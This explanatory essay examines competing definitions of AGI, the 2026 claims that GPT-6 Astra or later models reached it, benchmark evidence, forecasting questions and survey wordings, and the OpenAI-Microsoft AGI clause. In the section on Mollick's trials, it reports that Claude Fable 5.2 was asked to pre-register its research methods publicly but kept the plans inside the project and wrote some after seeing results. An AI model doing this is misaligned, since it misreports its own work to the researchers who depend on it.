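The "singularity" is the point at which AI progress supposedly becomes impossible to predict or control. Seth expects people to recognise it only in hindsight. He says an exponential curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that we are at a turning point is no evidence that we are. Hindsight does help with some gradual changes. In December 2008, a committee of American economists announced that a recession had begun a year earlier, which they could tell because they had monthly records of jobs,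 income and production from before and after it began.

Even in hindsight, we can't date some gradual changes. Latin became Italian over several centuries, and historians can't name the year it happened, although they have many texts from the period. Parents and children understood each other throughout, so there was no first generation of Italian speakers.

If people agree on a measurable threshold, researchers could work out later when AGI arrived, as happens with recessions. But they may need to test old systems again with better methods, and that isn't always possible. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available to the public, and some would have needed major changes to the software that runs the tests.

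## The claims that AGI has already arrived

The arrival of AGI may be impossible to date, but several people have announced that it is already here. Each relied on a definition of AGI, often without stating it.

### Claims before GPT-6 Astra

Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig claimed in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. Musser reports that they based this on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word is an unusual task because doing it well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Completing "She left the ice cream in the sun, and when she came back it had..." requires knowing that ice cream melts. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it can go on to do almost anything else.

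Language and reasoning can be separate in people. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two don't separate so cleanly in language models. He may be right, but his definition requires only generality, with no minimum standard of performance. GPT-4 would count as AGI, although it scored only 27% on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues based on human abilities.

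In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that existing models already had general intelligence. They compared the models with individual people and said that nobody should demand perfection or mastery of every subject from a machine, since no person has either. This is a good answer to critics who want a machine to do everything, because plenty of intelligent people can't do calculus, for example. It is weaker when a machine lacks an ability that nearly every adult has, such as remembering what happened yesterday.

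Nvidia's Jensen Huang first declared "We've achieved AGI" in March 2026 (Kahn, 2026). According to an online summary of Kahn's article, Huang's standard was an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. TechSpot (2026) reports that he also cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. The $1 billion standard is a poor one because nearly all intelligent people would fail it. An AI might also meet it once, with a fashionable product and eager investors, and still be unable to do a bookkeeper's job.

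Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but said a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He has since called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported.

### What Brockman claimed, and what OpenAI claimed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman's weakest claim at the press briefing was that it was reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. He also predicted that people would later date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. His strongest claim was "I think we're there", though he left reporters to decide for themselves, according to TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

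Brockman's main reason was that Astra can operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported that Brockman thought this ability could mark the start of the AGI era. Brockman explained why in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Until recently, programmers had to write a special connection for each piece of software an AI was to use, and many programs didn't allow one. A model that can use the screen can in principle use any program an office worker can, which would make it much more general if it uses the programs well.

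In the same interview, which Stratechery recorded before the launch, he was more cautious about the date. He said Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That claim depends on both what people mean by AGI and what the models can do, and he gave no evidence about either.

Press reports differ on whether the company made the claim too. The headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes to OpenAI words that Brockman used to close the briefing. Android Authority reported that the company wasn't officially calling Astra AGI, and OpenAI's launch post supports this. The post calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" but never calls it AGI. The claim was therefore Brockman's, although he is OpenAI's president and made it at the company's briefing.

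Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads "AGI era" as a historical claim rather than a measurement. The first smartphone lacked many features of today's phones, but it still began the smartphone era. If this is what Brockman meant, Astra could begin the AGI era without being AGI, and no current test could prove him wrong. Bauschard's own verdict is "Proto-AGI". Siegler, a technology writer, noticed that Brockman and Altman were already describing the moment as if in hindsight, and doubted there would be a single moment to look back on.

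### Huang's announcement and the replies

On 6 September Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived, crediting Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it. Fortune (2026) noted that he had deleted an earlier version of the post that gave the number as 300,000. He also promised another 400,000 chips, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

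According to Forrester, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and accused him of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, since Nvidia sells more chips if its customers believe the chips produce AGI. That incentive is a good reason not to take his word for it, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

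On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. TNW inferred that he and Huang saw the model differently. They may have, but their statements are compatible, because someone who believed that AGI had arrived might want to slow down for that reason.

Other researchers doubted that Astra was general enough. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He doesn't expect there ever to be a single test for AGI, because AGI is meant to be general. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

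### Astra's scores

Most of the published evidence comes from OpenAI's launch post. The ARC-AGI-3 figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which ran that test itself.

| Test | Astra | Best rival in OpenAI's tables |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games, standard harness | 62.7% | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 games, provider's harness | 99.9% | No comparable score |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
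| OSWorld 2.0, using a computer, with partial credit | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench, professional tasks | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, academic questions, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because of what Astra could carry over from one step to the next. Under the standard harness, it kept only the notes it chose to write. The provider's harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. These additions helped so much that Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

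The standard harness puts a model in roughly the position of an exam candidate who has to leave the room every few minutes and forgets everything except what is in a notebook. The people ARC Prize tested kept their memories throughout, so Astra's 99.9% is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, because all of them get the same conditions. Astra's score on it is also impressive, since OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. But OpenAI's table puts that 7.8% beside Astra's 99.9%, which makes the improvement look larger than it was under equal conditions.

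ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public. For each level of each game, it took the median number of actions among the people who finished. Astra, with the provider's harness, used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could win the games.

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and these games have fixed rules and definite goals. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also reported that a harness built by Nvidia had enabled Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic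 model, to clear every level. Treating mastery of these games as proof of AGI therefore raises the question of whether Opus 5 qualifies too.

Astra's other scores are uneven, with nearly full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4 but less than half marks on AutomationBench. Its OSWorld score may overstate its usefulness, because the test gives partial credit and a client may have no use for a form that is nine-tenths complete. On an index that the research firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1, so it is hard to see why Astra would count as AGI if Fable 5.1 does not.

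Small differences in the table may mean little. OpenAI changed five figures in the launch post after publishing it, and Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The company told Fortune that most evaluations are uncertain by a few percentage points, which is more than Astra's lead on OSWorld.

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. Nobody had tested Astra on several of them, including the Turing test, for which the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The society also warned against crediting Astra with everything OpenAI's systems could do. A more capable, unreleased model had produced the company's Navier-Stokes proof, and Astra had only helped put the proof into a form that a computer could check. A company might have a system for each human ability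 without any one of them being general.

### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had chosen for a bet at the end of 2024. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Ordinary people can do about four of the tasks: follow the plot of a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write a short biography without inventing anything, and learn the basics of a new video game. Three others require professional skill: writing a persuasive legal brief without made-up cases, writing more than 10,000 lines of working code from a plain description, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The last three are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery,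 all with little or no human help.

Forrester objected that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The scoring supports this objection, because an AI that did the first seven tasks perfectly would still have to produce at least one prize-winning work to reach eight, so almost no human could pass.

But Marcus and Brundage offered success at all eight tasks as strong evidence of generality, not as a minimum requirement. Winning an Olympic medal is strong evidence that someone is fit, but most fit people don't have one. So failing to do all eight would not show that Astra isn't AGI. No one has published a full attempt. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that Astra might manage the video game. Its work on the Navier-Stokes proof is relevant to translating proofs, although Bastounis and colleagues found that Astra can replace an argument instead of translating it.

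### Astra measured against each definition

The table applies the main definitions of AGI to the evidence on Astra. "Untested" means that the published results don't settle the question.

| Definition | Verdict | Evidence, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: generality, at any level of skill | Met | Earlier language models also met it |
| Turing test | Untested | GPT-4.5 passed, but there is no result for Astra |
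| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Untested | Results for short games, but none for a language or a trade |
| Morris and colleagues, level 2: matches typical skilled adults at most cognitive tasks | Untested | An agreed list of tasks, with scores from skilled adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten human abilities | Untested | A complete score, especially for long-term memory |
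| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not met | Under half marks on AutomationBench, and no ability to do manual work |
| Nilsson: able to do most paid jobs | Not met | His list includes cleaning, and Astra has no body |
| Wozniak: makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Not met | A robot that Astra could control well enough |
| Karnofsky: change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Untested | Years of economic data |
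| Huang, March 2026: builds a $1 billion company | Untested | Such a company |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Untested | Results for most of the tasks, judged by experts |

The only definition Astra clearly meets is the one with no minimum standard of skill. The verdict on the charter is the most open to challenge, because someone could argue that "work" should mean only work on a computer, and that a better harness would raise the AutomationBench score. But the charter also requires a "highly autonomous" system, and OpenAI estimates that its agents still can't complete most of the company's longer research tasks without help.

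Many of the verdicts are "untested" because the definitions cover much more than the benchmarks measure. Huang's announcement therefore went well beyond the evidence. Critics who say that Astra isn't AGI have a strong case under the definitions based on work, but under most of the others they also lack the test results to prove it.

### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Mollick tested a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026. Unlike Huang, he first stated his definition of AGI, which compares an AI with human experts at work done on a computer. In One Useful Thing he called the result "Jagged AGI", because Fable still fell well short of people at parts of many tasks.

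In one trial, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering all 35 major works on the syllabus, with notes from Auden's published criticism. Mollick thought this would have taken people months, and found no major errors. But the first version was so dull that he called it "a brutal slog", and the next was a childish game in which the reader rang bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it identified none of them itself.

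Mollick also asked Fable for original research on entrepreneurship. Fable chose the question, found the data and estimated that when Colorado cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. He had asked it to register its methods publicly in advance, but it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

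Nobody has fully checked the paper, but these trials show that the argument is no longer about simple errors. Mollick found the remaining gaps hard to describe, and wasn't always sure whether the model lacked taste or he had given poor instructions. Both faults in the paper matter for his definition, because most human experts would probably notice that it was far too long to publish, and a scientist who wrote the plan after seeing the results could get into serious trouble.

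### Claims that the singularity has begun

Elon Musk and Altman had earlier claimed that the singularity had begun, according to Live Science. Musk went further on 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, when he wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. He didn't say which model he meant or give any specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

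LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots couldn't match an untrained eight-year-old. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". People quoted by NDTV replied that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars were already carrying passengers. Teenagers do know a great deal about roads and moving objects before their first lesson, but LeCun had also pointed out that car companies have billions of hours of driving data, so prior experience alone doesn't explain the difference.

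A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show superintelligence under most definitions. Bostrom's, for example, covers virtually all domains, and the proof solved one problem in one domain. A mathematician also worked on it with the model, so the proof shows what the two could do together.

The claim that the singularity has arrived, in the sense of progress that nobody can predict or control, needs different evidence. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November, including the Riemann proof and a proposed way to reconcile gravity with quantum theory. It concludes that people still choose the problems, suggest the first strategies and interpret the results, "yet the threshold has clearly been crossed". It is unclear which threshold this could be if people still do that work.

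Many of the November results also lacked independent checks. Inc. Russia pointed out that AI can't shorten the experiments needed in physics, chemistry and biology. It also reported that DeepMind co-founder Legg had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, so he evidently doesn't think it is already here.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Brockman and ARC Prize agree on both of Astra's scores in the games, but only Brockman concludes that AGI has arrived. Much of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means, because ARC Prize's definition covers every skill a person can learn and Brockman's standard is looser. Part of it is factual, because nobody knows whether a system that learns small games faster than people would also learn an unfamiliar job faster. An employer could find out by giving Astra and several new employees the same job for three months.

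Walsh's remark about the eight-year-old is also a factual claim, which anyone with access to Astra can test by looking for examples. Finding one would prove Walsh right but wouldn't refute Agüera y Arcas, who already accepts that general systems can be bad at many things. Musk and LeCun disagree about whether a machine has to be good at physical tasks to count as superintelligent. They don't seem to disagree about what the Riemann proof established or what cars can do.

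Disagreements about what counts as memory are easy to confuse with disagreements about what Astra can do. Astra can keep notes during a long project and search its earlier work. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system remembers by changing its network or by writing things down is a detail, as long as it learns and adapts as users expect. Hendrycks and colleagues would give the notes little or no credit. An experiment could show whether Astra, six months into a job, still acts on instructions from the first week, but no experiment can settle which side is using the word "memory" correctly.

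## How definitions change forecasts

If one person forecasts AGI in 2028 and another in 2050, they may expect different rates of progress, or they may define AGI differently. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" but didn't define AGI. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that prediction. Benaich grades his own predictions every year and, when one has several conditions, requires all of them to be met, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

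### Two questions on Metaculus

Forecasting websites try to prevent this problem with resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a question counts as answered. Two long-running Metaculus questions ask when somebody will announce the first "weakly general AI" and the first "general AI system". Each requires a single system to pass four tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* gives the easier set, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces the harder one.

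| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, an annual contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | 90% on average in a broad set of exam questions, and at least 75% in every subject |
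| Problem solving | A better score than three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam | 90% of job-interview programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
| Who could pass | A typical college-educated person | At least some people |

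Both questions also require the system to be "unified". For example, it must be able to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game, so combining four specialised programs is not enough.

Metaculus first called the easier set of tests "artificial general intelligence" and later renamed it "weakly general AI". An old Metaculus date for AGI and a new one may therefore be based on different tests.

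Even the harder set is a poor match for most definitions of AGI. It doesn't test long-term memory or whole jobs, and the person who opened Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a system unable to develop new abilities could still qualify. Bettors gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, though with very little play money at stake. But the model car test would exclude an AI that could do all office work and had no good robot to control.

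Metaculus publishes the median forecast for each question, which is the date by which forecasters give a 50% chance of success. The site's pages showed these dates over the past year:

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 | 67 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 56 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 50 |
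| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 |

Between November 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for the harder question moved eight months earlier, while the date for the easier one moved nine months later. The later date more likely reflects forecasters' growing doubt that anyone would run the easier tests and report the results than a decline in AI systems' ability to handle pronouns and school mathematics.

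Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, and in October the median answer was 28 months. Counting from the weak AGI forecast of September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast for the first general AI system. Only 357 people had answered this question, compared with about 1,900 for the general system, and adding medians from different questions isn't strictly valid. Still, the order is odd unless many forecasters expect a superintelligence that can't meet the general system question's requirements, which include building a model Ferrari.

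### Outdated tests

The tests in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) were reasonable when the question opened, but some can now keep a capable model from qualifying. One condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A model trained on most of the Internet has almost certainly been trained on more than that, so it would fail the condition even if it could do research mathematics. Another test uses *Montezuma's Revenge*, which was once a famous challenge for AI, but a company that sells AI for business uses such as legal work has little reason to test its model on a 1984 video game.

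*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one with opponents trying to make the system fail. GPT-4.5 has since passed a Turing test, but somebody would have to decide whether a conversation of five or fifteen minutes is close enough to the original contest.

A question with four conditions stays open until a system meets the last one. If a system has an even chance of passing each test by the end of 2027, and the chances are independent, it has a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four. In practice the chances rise together, but the date still depends on the test that takes longest to pass. One user of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. When that market opened, the median forecast on Metaculus was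 18 October 2025.

Suppose a system could pass everything in March 2027, but nobody tries it on the game until June 2029. The forecast would then be wrong by 27 months, although no ability was missing. The rules reduce this risk by letting developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the criteria, without demonstrating every test. They also prevent a slow vote from changing the answer. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote, but the answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities. A delay in testing or announcing the system would still change the answer.

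This backdating may explain why forecasters in October gave about a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may have forgotten to update their forecasts, while others may have thought that a qualifying system was already public but nobody had confirmed it.

Metaculus could replace the outdated tests, but that would create a new question whose forecasts couldn't be compared with the old ones.

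### One survey, two wordings

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, found that wording had a much larger effect. In its 2023 survey, it asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked another 774 the same question about every *occupation*, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts told respondents to consider only feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore roles such as juror in which being human is itself an advantage.

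The forecast dates for automating every task and every occupation should be nearly the same, because a machine that does every task of a surgeon better and more cheaply than the surgeon can also do the surgeon's job. Occupations therefore can't be fully automated later than tasks, and they might be automated slightly earlier, since some tasks, such as raising one's own children, aren't part of any occupation. Yet the researchers put the full automation of occupations 69 years after that of tasks.

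The order of the questions may have contributed. Researchers estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before estimating one for all occupations. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may notice obstacles they wouldn't think of when reading "every task". Researchers may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions, or have taken "task" to mean something short and self-contained.

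Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest survey, reports that AI Impacts still can't explain the gap. The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey, in which researchers expected full automation of labour to take 122 years (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

| Year of answers | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
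|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Eight years of progress in AI brought the first date forward by 19 years, but changing the wording moves the latest date by 56 years, so a single date from one of these surveys is weak evidence of when anything will happen. Changes between surveys are better evidence because the wording stays the same, and both dates have moved much earlier since 2022.

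AI Impacts published the latest figures in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. About 10% of the researchers it invited replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it used to find people to invite.

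Some changes to the definition of AGI should change the date forecast for its arrival. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecasts were a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of people's current paid tasks within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50. These forecasts are consistent, since the last tasks may be the hardest, but the wait for AGI could double depending on whether "most" in OpenAI's charter is read as 90% or 99%.

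### The main forecasts side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). In spring 2026 it asked them when AI would beat the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs, as Lee summarises the definition. The experts' median date was 2050.

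That date assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of this was 80%, so the two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving must be later, so a newspaper that reports "experts expect AGI in 2050" has left out an important condition.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects a government to slow companies down could accept the forecasts and still expect the automated coder much later.

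Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he had said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. The article doesn't define AGI, but in April Hassabis had listed continuous learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems, so he is probably using a fairly demanding standard.

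| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Who answered, and when | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests | None | About 1,800 users, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes four harder tests | None | About 1,900 users, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Feasibility only | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
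| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Feasibility only | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats top professionals at most non-physical work | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Experts, April to May 2026 | 2050 |
| AI Futures Project | A company would give up its programmers before its AI | Progress as fast as technically feasible | Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland, August 2026 | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
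| Hassabis | AGI, without a stated definition | None stated | One person, October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |

### Definition, pace and declaration

These dates span more than 70 years. To see how much of that range comes from definitions, we need to compare forecasts that differ in little else. The two AI Impacts questions come closest, because people from the same field answered both in the same month, and the gap between their dates is the largest in the table.

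People who use the same definition also disagree about the pace of progress. The three AI Futures forecasters share a definition, a model and much of their evidence, but their median dates for the automated coder still differ by more than two years. They differ far more about how long it could take if progress disappoints. Daniel Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that it arrives by April 2030, while Eli Lifland doesn't reach 90% until October 2070. Similarly, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

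New evidence can quickly change how fast people expect AI to progress. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the fastest in the group, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

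Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's internal data. In that data, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* had predicted. The disagreement is about facts, so another year of data from inside the companies should help to settle it.

Faster forecasts have recently been more accurate, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. But the comparison covers only months, and accurate short-term forecasts don't show that someone's forecasts for 2050 are right.

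Some forecasts also depend on how people will behave once a system exists. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel who is certain that AGI will arrive, but expects colleagues to keep arguing about it, should put the chance of agreement below 100%. In November 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI laboratory would claim AGI by the end of the year, which is a forecast about announcements as much as technology. Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI seriously. This is a reason to treat his date differently from an anonymous forecast, though it doesn't make the date insincere.

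In October 2026, the website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed. The sample is small, but different views about the pace of progress can't alone explain the 24-year gap between that answer and the panel's median of 2050, because the disagreement is also about whether AGI exists today.

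No cause can be given a fixed share of the spread, because the causes affect one another. Mowshowitz expects a system that can take over AI research to lead quickly to one that can do nearly everything else. If he is right, the two definitions will be met at close to the same time, but if progress is slow, they could be met decades apart. The gap between the two Metaculus questions fell from 67 months to 38 in a year, which is consistent with forecasters coming to expect faster progress.

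### Forecasting narrower milestones

Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and predict specific events. The 2016 AI Impacts survey covered 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and translating languages. More recently, Richard Ren gave an 85% chance that an AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the end of August 2026. He also gave a 60% chance that AI would clearly beat most trained people at forecasting world events by the end of November, and listed results that would count as a "yes".

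People can soon check predictions like these and learn whose judgement to trust, as Todd did. Such predictions also reveal disagreements that a single date for AGI would hide. For example, two people may agree about when AI will write most software but disagree about when robots will fold laundry.

But an easily checked event may turn out not to matter. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A high score therefore became weaker evidence of programming skill before Ren's deadline arrived. Metaculus forecasters agree closely on the best score anyone will achieve on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027, with half of their probability between 94.4% and 98.3%. Their agreement is of little use for predicting the future of AI, because the benchmark is nearly saturated.

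The automated coder is a more useful milestone, since an AI that could replace a company's programmers would matter whatever anyone called it. It is also harder to observe, because no company is likely to have to choose between firing all its programmers and giving up AI, so forecasters have to use a substitute. The AI Futures Project at first used METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

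By August the group preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest model assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

months until the automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that the present speed-up (u) was 2, that AI would count as an automated coder at a speed-up (U) of 20, and that the doubling time (d) was 5 months. These estimates give 21 months, or May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Changing the estimate of the present speed-up moves the date much more. METR found a speed-up of at most 1.2 in a study that it thought understated the effect, which would give May 2029, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4, which would give September 2027. For this milestone, better measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers today would improve the forecast more than a more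 exact definition would.

A narrow milestone still leaves out what made people interested in AGI. A nurse who learns that AI will replace programmers in 2028 doesn't know what will happen to nursing. Lifland and colleagues connect the two because they expect AI to improve itself rapidly, but someone who doesn't expect this can accept their date for the automated coder without concluding anything about nursing.

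The most important events may also be hard to observe. Mowshowitz lists several events that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, including the first system with a given ability, the point when people are no longer involved in AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Many people would care most about the last of these, but no benchmark could show when it happened. Forecasters can predict events that usually come earlier, such as the automation of research, but they would have to explain why those events should lead to it. That explanation might be wrong even if every date they predicted was right.

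## Definitions in contracts, laws and proposed limits on AI

In a contract or law, the definition of AGI can decide who owns a technology or which companies must follow a rule, whereas a forecaster who leaves it undefined risks little more than an argument about who was right. Until April 2026, one of the most valuable contracts in the AI industry depended on what counted as AGI.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

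Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology. OpenAI didn't want any investor to control AGI, so the agreement covered only technology it built before reaching AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. Microsoft would then lose its privileged access (Exame, 2026).

This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim for as long as possible. Drought insurance has the same problem, since the farmer has a reason to declare a drought and the insurer has a reason to deny it. Some policies therefore pay out whenever a particular weather station records less than a fixed amount of rain.

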